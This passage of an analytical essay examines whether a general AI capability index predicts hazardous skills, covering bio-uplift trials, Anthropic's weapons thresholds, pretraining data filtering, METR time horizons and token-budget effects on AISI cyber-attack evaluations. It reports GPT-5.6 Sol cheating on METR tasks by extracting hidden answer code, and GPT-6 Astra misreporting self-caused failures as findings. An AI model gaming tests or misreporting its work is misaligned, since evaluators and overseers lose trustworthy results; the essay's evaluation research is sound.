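The small benefit in the 2025 trial has two competing explanations. One is that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. If that was the main obstacle, better models should help only a little. The other is that the 2025 models gave bad advice, in which case models should become more helpful in the laboratory as their general capability improves.

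In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers from SecureBio and RAND tried to separate these explanations by going back to the participants' notebooks and conversations. They focused on the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose fragments from a collection of 17 and a suitable method before starting any laboratory work. A good model should be able to make both choices correctly from the sequences. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having requested the right ones, but many had also requested wrong fragments and then used those.

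In the reanalysis, only 33 of the 60 people used the right fragments in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used the right method. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% (12 of 56) under the original count.

Both obstacles evidently mattered. About half of the people who requested materials had already lost any chance of success before they began the final assembly, but 17 of the 29 who had chosen correctly still failed. That 41% success rate may be too high for novices in general, since people who noticed or avoided a model's mistakes were probably more careful in the laboratory too. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. A new trial could therefore find a larger benefit, but correct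 advice alone does not show how many novices would complete the work.

Other SecureBio scientists doubt that tacit knowledge offers much protection. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue from their own laboratory experience that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic skills. If they are right, the 2025 trial might understate how dangerous models are because it included more difficult steps. But the trial's participants had a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and several weeks of paid-for materials, which many attackers would lack.

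Automation could also reduce the need for practical skill. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments. People still built the laboratory, prepared the chemicals and fixed some equipment failures, and the demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells. Turner points out that this does not show that a novice could use such a system for dangerous work. Still, better equipment could make a model more useful without any change in its capability index.

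### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Developers have to make decisions before trials like these can give a clear answer. Anthropic uses two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. The lower level, CB-1, is the threshold mentioned earlier, and covers helping people with basic technical training with existing kinds of weapon. A model reaches the higher level, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts whom even a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

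In June 2026, Anthropic decided to treat Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it was not fully confident in either judgement. For CB-1, it found that the model could provide specific information that would save even experts considerable time, and it applied the corresponding safeguards. It described the CB-2 judgement as "much less clear" than for earlier models, placed Mythos 5 near the threshold, and thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

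The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from an exercise with a beneficial purpose. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were experts in plant disease. Two of the three teams without such an expert produced better plans than every team with one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. But all six teams used the model, so nobody knows how they would have ranked without it, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

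Other results showed the model's limits. In a trial with five teams planning a biological catastrophe, reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. The model's assessments were often too optimistic, and it sometimes carried out a request even after identifying a flaw in it. Anthropic gave most weight to these failures of judgement and to the lack of new ideas. It also found that getting the best scientific work out of the model usually took a lot of expertise, so how much danger the model adds depends greatly on who uses it.

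Anthropic has judged later models similarly. It treated Opus 5, whose general ability is close to that of Mythos 5, as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, though "with some uncertainty". These judgements are consistent with the idea that models with equal general capability are equally hazardous. But with only two thresholds, models could differ a great deal in biological skill and still fall into the same category.

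### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Developers can try to lower a model's biological skill by removing dangerous material from its pretraining data. If this leaves general scores unchanged, two models with the same capability index can differ in how much hazardous knowledge they have.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. They used a list of keywords to find documents that might help someone create a biological threat, then used a classifier to choose which of those to remove. The models trained on filtered text had much less knowledge of biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

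The effect was also hard to reverse. The researchers tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and the filtered models resisted this far better than models protected by methods applied after initial training. This matters most for open-weight models such as gpt-oss. Its biology scores rose mainly because OpenAI's researchers removed its refusals and gave it a browser.

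In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Anthropic used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. The filtering cut the model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by about a third and had little effect on ordinary abilities, including science and coding. The reduction is smaller than a developer would want, but it shows that scores for harmful knowledge and ordinary abilities can change separately.

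These results contradict a strict version of "equal index, equal hazard", at least for recalled knowledge. They are weaker evidence about reasoning and laboratory help, because removing documents about dangerous viruses leaves most ordinary biology in the training data, and a more capable model might work out some of the missing information from it. AISI calls the evidence for filtering early and considers it unclear how precise and effective filtering can be in practice.

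O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. An attacker who already has the right documents can therefore get around much of the protection, but one who doesn't know what to look for would get less help from a filtered model than from an ordinary one.

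## Long-horizon autonomy: time horizons against the index

A time horizon is measured in hours of human work, so it can show whether a dangerous capability is growing faster than general capability in all models at once, which a domain index cannot. So far the horizon for software tasks has stayed close to what the capability index predicts, and both began to rise faster in 2024. But a model's horizon varies enormously between kinds of work, and two models with nearly the same index can differ considerably on work that takes judgement.

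### How METR estimates a time horizon

The time-horizon measure comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). AI agents often seemed to have the skills for each step of a task but struggle to string many steps together, so METR measured how long a task they could complete.

The suite METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. It then gives each model a scaffold and six attempts at every task, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

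P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human expert, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as the one behind the ECI, except that the logarithm of human time replaces a benchmark's difficulty. In METR's original suite, β averaged about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

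The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes 80%. The odds of success there are 4 to 1, which gives

log₂(h / t) = ln 4 / β ≈ 1.39 / 0.6 ≈ 2.3

and 2^2.3 is about 5. A model with a 50% horizon of five hours therefore has an 80% horizon of about one hour. The two horizons have grown at very similar rates, so the choice hardly affects a trend, but it matters when comparing levels. AISI's cyber horizons, for instance, use 80%.

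A time horizon is an average over tasks of very uneven difficulty. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human experts were new to each project, and someone who already knew the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do an experienced employee's day of work.

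METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 7 months since 2019, and perhaps every 4 months in 2024, the year the first reasoning models appeared. The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year at the 7-month rate and 8-fold at the 4-month rate.

### Horizons too long to measure

By early 2026 the best models were succeeding at nearly all of METR's tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. Estimates below that were already very uncertain, and METR (2026) gave an interval for Claude Opus 4.5 that spans a factor of 11. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the interval for Opus 4.6 is about as wide.

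GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR (2026) counts the model's attempts to cheat, and METR does not consider any of the resulting figures robust. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Model | Estimated 50% horizon | Uncertainty |
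|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure | about 71 hours without the cheating attempts, over 270 if they count as successes |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | from a newer suite with longer tasks |

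*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the new round of tests in November 2026 that produced the figure for GPT-6 Astra. METR had added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. The estimates for individual models roughly agree with that rate. A 40-hour working week is 3.3 times the horizon of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released seven months before GPT-6 Astra, and this implies a doubling every four months. In January, Cotra had expected a horizon of only 24 hours by the end of the year.

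The doubling time is more trustworthy than any single horizon. METR (2026) lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% when it corrected one modelling mistake. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. If METR's strongest experts attempted the hardest tasks, the human times for those tasks are too short and the true doubling time could be different, but this possible bias remains untested.

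### Index points and doublings

Ho and colleagues looked for a date when the capability index began to rise faster, and the best fit was April 2024. In the paper's original units, the frontier rose by 0.352 per year before that date and 0.689 per year after it, a 1.95-fold acceleration. METR's doubling time fell from 7 months to 4, a 1.75-fold acceleration.

Ho and colleagues also fitted an equation that converts a model's index into a horizon in minutes:

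h = exp(3.69 Cₘ − 4.58)

It accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. For GPT-5, with an index of 2.65, it gives about three hours, which is somewhat above METR's measurement. A doubling of the horizon takes ln 2 / 3.69, or about 0.19 units, so each rate of progress on the index implies a doubling time:

| Period | Rise in the index per year | Doubling time implied by the index | METR's doubling time |
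|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | 0.352 | 6.4 months | about 7 months |
| After April 2024 | 0.689 | 3.3 months | about 4 months |

The same equation tests Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to a doubling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on the ECI and 0.84 apart in the paper's units, so the equation's 0.19 units per doubling are about 4.5 points. The rule summarized the data behind it well.

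Predicting the horizons of the newest models in 2026 is a harder test of the relationship, because those models were not part of the fit. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166, which is 16 points above GPT-5. At five points per doubling, its horizon should be about 21 hours, which is 2^3.2, or about 9, times GPT-5's. The reported horizon of a working week is about twice that and would mean a doubling for every four points. The prediction did well, given that METR's estimates have usually been uncertain by a factor of two in each direction and the two models' horizons come from different task suites.

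Anthropic's own index would have been a worse guide to time horizons. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimates that the index has risen nearly twice as fast since October 2025. If horizons had sped up equally, they would now double about every two months. The public ECI rose 16 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, or just under 15 points a year, which shows no such acceleration.

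### Whether one cause moved both

The 2024 acceleration in the index could be a false alarm. When Ho and colleagues applied their method to artificial data with a steady trend, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The change in the real data also falls just short of their twofold threshold. METR's similar result makes a false alarm less likely, but only to the extent that the two measures are independent.

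Time horizons and the ECI are not fully independent. Both rise over time, which alone produces a strong correlation, and Ho and colleagues did not remove the time trend before fitting their equation. Direct overlap is probably a smaller problem. Epoch AI includes METR's results in its collection of benchmarks (Epoch AI, *METR Time Horizons*), but the index formula needs scores between 0 and 1, and a horizon is a length of time. The two measures do draw on similar kinds of task, since many of the ECI's benchmarks test programming.

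If similar tasks explained the agreement, a programming benchmark should predict horizons especially well, but SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, did worse than guessing the average horizon for every model. The index did much better than the typical single benchmark, which explained 62% of the variation in horizons. These comparisons involve few models, but they suggest that the horizon depends on something broader than the coding skill that one test measures.

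Reasoning training is the obvious candidate for a common cause. Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. Developers probably put their best work into reasoning models after that date, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of the training.

The pattern across tasks also fits. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, which mostly concern programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Progress on WeirdML V2, where models work without external tools, did not accelerate in the same way, though the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

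The timing fits less well, because the break in April 2024 comes five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. This is a weak objection, since a line fitted to a small number of frontier models can easily put the break a few months too early.

Part of the apparent acceleration in horizons may also come from METR's tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In this analysis, tasks that take humans 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By the equation above, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023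 and o1 had one of about 46 minutes in December 2024, so the best models crossed this easier range just as horizon growth seemed to speed up. This effect can't explain the rapid growth since then, because horizons were already longer than 30 minutes.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the more general objection that no measure of AI capability has equal-sized units the way the Celsius scale does, so whether progress "doubled in speed" depends on the scale. This weakens any claim about how much AI progress accelerated in 2024. It matters less for the finding relevant here, that the index and the horizon have kept roughly the same relation to each other.

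That relation is evidence that the time horizon and the index rise together. It is much weaker evidence for route independence, the claim that the relation holds however a developer raises the index. If reasoning training raised both measures, nobody has yet seen what happens to the horizon when a developer raises the index in some other way.

### The same pace at very different levels

METR's suite covers a narrow range of work. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), researchers used published results to estimate horizons for other kinds of task:

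| Kind of work | 50% horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and competition mathematics | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website as a person would | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving a Tesla | from a separate method | about 20 months |

A 50-fold gap is about 5.6 doublings (log₂ 50), or 23 months of progress at four months per doubling. This is consistent with METR's estimate that computer use is about two years behind the other intellectual tasks. As long as both horizons double at the same rate, the gap stays 50-fold and the delay two years.

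The shared-trend reading predicts this kind of equal growth. But because the levels differ, a model that can do a two-hour software task can't necessarily do a two-hour task of another kind. Inferring the time horizon for a dangerous skill from the one for software also requires knowing the gap between them.

This comparison is consistent with the claim of "equal index, equal hazard". If every model were 50 times worse at operating a computer than at programming, two models with the same index would still be equally good at operating a computer. The claim fails only if the gap differs from model to model.

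"Similar" growth rates can still differ widely. A horizon that doubles every two months grows 64-fold in a year, while one that doubles every six months grows fourfold. Driving horizons grow even more slowly. Over five years, a 20-month doubling time gives an 8-fold increase, while a 4-month one gives a 30,000-fold increase. So skills that are all improving won't necessarily stay within a fixed distance of each other.

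The estimates are noisy. For some benchmarks METR had only an overall score, so it assumed a slope of 0.6, and many of the human times are guesses. A single weak component can also cause a low horizon. OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks, attributes 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, so fixing that fault might quickly close much of the gap. METR included no dangerous skills in the comparison, though it listed tests of hacking and laboratory protocols as future work. In AISI's later estimates, cyber horizons grew at nearly the same rate as software horizons.

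### Work that a program can't grade

A model acting on its own in the world would often have to decide what is worth doing and notice when a result makes no sense. METR's original tasks test little of this, because each has a clear goal and is scored automatically. METR found that models perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

The November update included tasks that need more judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

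Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons projected from the ECI with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At 80% success, the projected horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If the gap stayed that size, it would amount to a delay of less than two years, similar to the one for computer use. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. If that continued, autonomy at real work would fall further behind the index. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish this, and the benchmark horizons are extrapolated.

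In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. Graders applied the standards they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. They did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying.

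In November, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie at the top of the ECI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested, including these two, met the employee standard on any task. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

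The index formula can convert the 17-point gap into index points. Going from 65% to 82% raises the log-odds of success by 0.9, which corresponds to about 4 index points with a steep slope of 0.21, like ARC-AGI's, and about 11 with WeirdML's slope of 0.08. At the recent pace, that is between three and nine months of progress, despite nearly equal index scores. This is fairly direct evidence against "equal index, equal hazard" for autonomy, though it rests on a small set of tasks from one employer.

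Claude models have historically done better on long practical tasks than their general level would suggest, as the second component of Epoch AI's benchmark data showed. Skill at software can't fully explain this. Lee gives Fable 5.1 a software index of 167 and a general index of 164, while GPT-6 Astra has 164 and 166. Their domain residuals are therefore +3 and −2, yet the two models tied on Epoch AI's tasks in October.

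## Computation and tools added at use

Effective compute counts only training, so it leaves out the computation that people spend on each task when they use a model. They can let it reason for longer, give it more attempts, run several copies at once or put it in a better scaffold. Most benchmark scores don't reflect the effect of this added computation either, because testers usually stop the model at a fixed token budget. In cyber tests, larger budgets have raised success rates considerably, and newer models have gained more than older ones.

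### Cyberattacks with larger budgets

AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, and on a simulated 7-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance rose log-linearly with tokens, so each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same amount. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The operator needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement.

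Newer models also did better at a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, with the average on the corporate network rising from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. A 59% gain on 9.8 steps gives 15.6, close to the average of 16 that AISI later reported for Opus 4.6. Raising the budget tenfold therefore seems to have added about 6 steps, compared with about 8 from eighteen months of new models. This comparison is rough because some steps are much harder than others. On the industrial attack, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of 7 steps, although Mythos Preview completed both attacks a few months later.

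AISI and Irregular also checked whether ordinary cyber evaluations stop too early. They reran some of their private tests on models from before and during November 2025, with limits of 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models also improved, but less.

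Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling over 4.6 doublings. A 25-point gain like this could take a model past a safety threshold without further training. At AISI's limit, an average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, which many attackers could afford. But each further gain of the same size costs twice as much as the last, so very hard tasks can stay out of reach.

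Some of the improvement came from the scaffold. Both organizations used a form of compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long attempt with a summary so that the model can continue after it fills its context window (the text it can process at once). AISI could not say precisely how much of the gain came from the scaffold rather than the models, though the comparison between older and newer models used the same type of scaffold.

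### Why newer models gain more

Later work at AISI suggests that testing with a small token budget understates the ability of newer models more than that of older ones. *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% cyber time horizon of frontier models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite is shorter than that. Among models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

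This weakens the earlier evidence that cyber skill has only kept pace with software, because the cyber doubling time of 4.7 months came from tests with the smaller budget. A trend 60% steeper would mean a doubling every 2.9 months, clearly faster than the 4.2 months for software horizons. The conversion is only illustrative, because the 60% figure covers a shorter period and the software trend might also steepen with a larger budget.

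The trend is steeper partly because longer tasks need more tokens. Across AISI's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, the number of tokens an agent needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. No model completed "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. A small budget therefore rules out the longest tasks first, which only newer models can do.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, distinguishes using more compute because a task is larger from using more compute on a task of the same size. If a model uses ten times the tokens on a task that would take a person ten times as long, its cost relative to human labour hasn't changed. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this first kind, and reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains that come from spending a larger fraction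 of the human cost. In both cases, a tester who stops the model too early will underestimate what it can do.

### When the budget decides which model is ahead

If two models gain different amounts from extra tokens, the gap between them depends on the budget. Suppose the success rate in per cent, s, follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

s = a + b log₁₀(T / 1 million)

T is the number of tokens, a is the success rate with 1 million tokens, and b is the points gained from each tenfold increase in T. Model A has a = 30 and b = 5, while model B has a = 20 and b = 15.

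| Budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 30% | 20% |
| 10 million tokens | 35% | 35% |
| 100 million tokens | 40% | 50% |

A tester with 1 million tokens would conclude that A is the more dangerous model, but an attacker with 100 million would get more from B, so no single number can rank the two correctly at every budget. A single number can mislead even when the same model is always ahead. If B started at 35%, it would lead at every budget, but its lead would grow from 5 points to 25.

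Performance curves do cross in practice, at least between people and AI agents. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents with expert contestants on a programming problem that has no known best solution. The ten best contestants started behind the agents but overtook them within days, as the agents' progress flattened.

There is weaker evidence that different models' curves cross. In a comment on Greenblatt's article, Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, pointed out that METR's curves of time horizon against cost cross for several OpenAI models. Ord accepted Greenblatt's reply that these curves show how far an agent had got when testers cut it off, not the best it could have done with that budget. An agent that expected to stop early might work quite differently.

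### Whether the index predicts what a budget buys

A defender of the capability index can reply that the ability to benefit from extra tokens is part of general capability. Better models keep track of long tasks and recover from mistakes, so models with a high index should have steep curves. If so, the curves would spread apart instead of crossing, and the index together with a stated budget would still predict the hazard.

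The simplest version of this reply doesn't require stronger models to have any special skill at using tokens. Suppose a tenfold budget multiplies every model's odds of success by 3. A model that starts at 5% rises to about 14%, while one that starts at 50% rises to 75%. The stronger model gains 25 points and the weaker one only 9, although the odds of both rise by the same factor. AISI's steeper trend in time horizons suggests that this effect is not the full explanation, because horizons are measured in hours, not percentage points.

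AISI's technical paper *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the reply. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how many points a model gained per tenfold increase in tokens once it had begun to solve tasks, and correlated this slope with the model's release date. The table also shows the average gain from increasing the budget from the usual published level to the largest tested.

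| Benchmark | Models | Correlation of slope with release date | Gain from the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's self-contained hacking tasks | 10 | 0.94 | not calculated |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 6 | 0.60 | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 6 | 0.60 | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 6 | 0.20 | 0.3 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 6 | 0.07 | 11.9 points |
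| HealthBench (medical advice) | 6 | −0.07 | 0.3 points |

The correlation depends only on order. A value of 0.60 among six models means that the newer model had the steeper curve in 12 of the 15 possible pairs, and 0.07 means 8 of 15, which is close to chance. The reply therefore fits the hacking results well, since nearly every newer model gained more, but it fits the Humanity's Last Exam results poorly, since newer models reached higher scores without steeper curves. Release date is only a stand-in for general capability, so even the hacking result doesn't show that two models with the same index have the same slope.

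How much a model gains from longer reasoning can depend heavily on the task. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares these gains for OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. The larger model, which took about nine times as much training compute, gained five times as much per extra token on a scientific coding test. On another benchmark, tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more, possibly because the tasks were easier. Each trend line is based on very few data points.

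A proper test would need success curves for many models from several developers, on the same hazardous tasks and with the same scaffold, over at least a hundredfold range of tokens. Researchers could then fit a slope for each model and check whether the index predicts the slopes of models left out of the fit. Pairs of models with nearly equal indices but different training would be the most useful. Researchers would also need each model's training compute to connect the result to effective compute.

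The index would also need its own stated budget for computation at use. Epoch AI takes each model's highest score across settings such as thinking effort, so the ECI already reflects some of this computation, and the amount may differ between models.

### Where extra computation stops helping

Independent attempts provide a useful baseline for judging whether a long run is worth its cost. Suppose one user makes n attempts at a problem and another makes m with the same model. Each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first user wins with probability

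n / (n + m)

With ten times as many attempts, that is 10/11, or 91%. Liu and colleagues compared this baseline with four coding agents working on 14 open-ended problems for up to 100 million tokens. At first, some agents improved faster than fresh attempts would have. By the largest budgets, all four were still improving, but more slowly than the baseline. On one packing puzzle, three medium-length sessions did better than one long session or ten short ones with the same total budget. An evaluator who tries only one way of dividing the tokens could therefore miss a more effective one.

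Longer reasoning can also reduce accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open models with 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Their accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens and then fell. These were small models without tools, so the result may not hold for current agents.

Making many attempts helps only if someone can recognize the right one. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents often produced a correct answer among several but failed to choose it. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the budget into ten attempts raised success on HealthBench from 50% to 78%, but they counted a success if any of the ten was good enough. A user who can't tell good medical advice from bad would not get that benefit.

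Success is easier to check in hacking than in biology, so extra computation should raise a model's cyber skill more than its practical help with biology, even when its index stays fixed. This is a plausible inference, but none of these studies compared the two hazards directly.

### Ord's argument about training compute

Some laws and proposals use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that computation added at use could derail this approach. A later, more cautious version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference compute to perform like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. Doing this for every user would be extremely expensive, but an attacker may need only a few very good answers, for instance about how to obtain a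 weapon, and could use the extra computation for those alone.

Ord thinks the most capable systems will probably still be ones that took a lot of compute to train, because models with more training also benefit from computation at use. He also notes that current methods often plateau, after which no amount of extra computation helps.

Ruiloba Portilla tested the argument on public benchmark results. At any given number of tokens, models with more training compute generally scored higher. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. Ruiloba Portilla's overall estimate is higher, with 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude) making up for a tenfold reduction in training compute. At these rates, making up for a thousandfold reduction would take roughly 3,000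 to 16,000 times as many tokens, a range that includes Ord's figure of 10,000.

The plateau is therefore a more serious objection to Ord's example than the exchange rate. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores stopped rising after a certain number of tokens in every release period, so a small model might never catch up however many tokens it used. But the data come mainly from question-answering tests and leave out repeated attempts with a check on the results. On AISI's hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. Ord's argument is probably stronger for cyber skill than for the abilities Ruiloba Portilla analysed, though nobody has shown a model making up a thousandfold deficit in training compute.

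Cost is a weaker barrier than it looks because it falls quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. At the estimated rate, an attack that costs $10,000 in computation today would cost $100 in two to three years. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small, cheap models and that costs could start to fall more slowly.

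Developers can also turn computation at use into better training by letting a model work on problems for a long time, training a new model to give the same answers quickly, and repeating the process. Ord points to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind trained this way. It reached an Elo rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves, and its network still played at a professional level without search. In October 2025, Ord knew of no developer that had made the full cycle work for language models. Ruiloba Portilla found only indirect evidence for it in 2026, such as smaller models and falling inference costs.

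## Forecasting a dangerous capability from a general index

To estimate when AI models will be able to carry out a particular attack, a forecaster can project a general index forward in time, then convert the projected index into a success rate on that attack. This can give a date for a capability that models barely have yet. The forecast can be wrong because the index may not rise at the projected pace, or because the success rate may stop following the index.

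### From a date to a success rate

Epoch AI projects the ECI by fitting a straight line to the scores of the 13 reasoning models that set a record on it between September 2024 and June 2026. The line rises by 14 points a year and reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval from 166 to 176. The interval accounts for uncertainty in past scores and the usual scatter of new models around the line.

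The conversion uses the same formula as the index:

success rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(I − D)))

I is the projected index, D is the difficulty of the hazardous task, and α is the slope. Epoch AI publishes curves of this kind for ordinary benchmarks. To fit one for a hazardous task, a forecaster needs results from several models of different strength, all run with the same scaffold and token budget. If every model fails, the results show only that D is high.

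For an invented task with α = 0.25 and D = 158, the method gives:

| Index | Success on the invented task | When Epoch AI's line reaches this index |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 12% | August 2025 |
| 158 | 50% | late February 2026 |
| 166 | 88% | late September 2026 |

The forecast is least certain in the middle of the curve. In late February 2026, the prediction interval around the line runs from about 155 to 162, so the success rate could be anywhere from a third to three quarters, even if α and D were known exactly. Near the top or bottom of the curve, the same error in the index would change the success rate much less.

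Epoch AI made this projection with data from 1 September 2026, and it can be compared with the scores of two later models. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September, within a point of the line. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, when the line was at 168. That is about five months ahead of the line and at the top of the prediction interval. On a harder hypothetical task with D = 170 and the same slope, a score of 174 instead of 168 would raise the expected success rate from 38% to 73%. Epoch AI re-estimates all scores as new data arrive, but this can move a model's score by only a point or so, which is too little to explain the gap.

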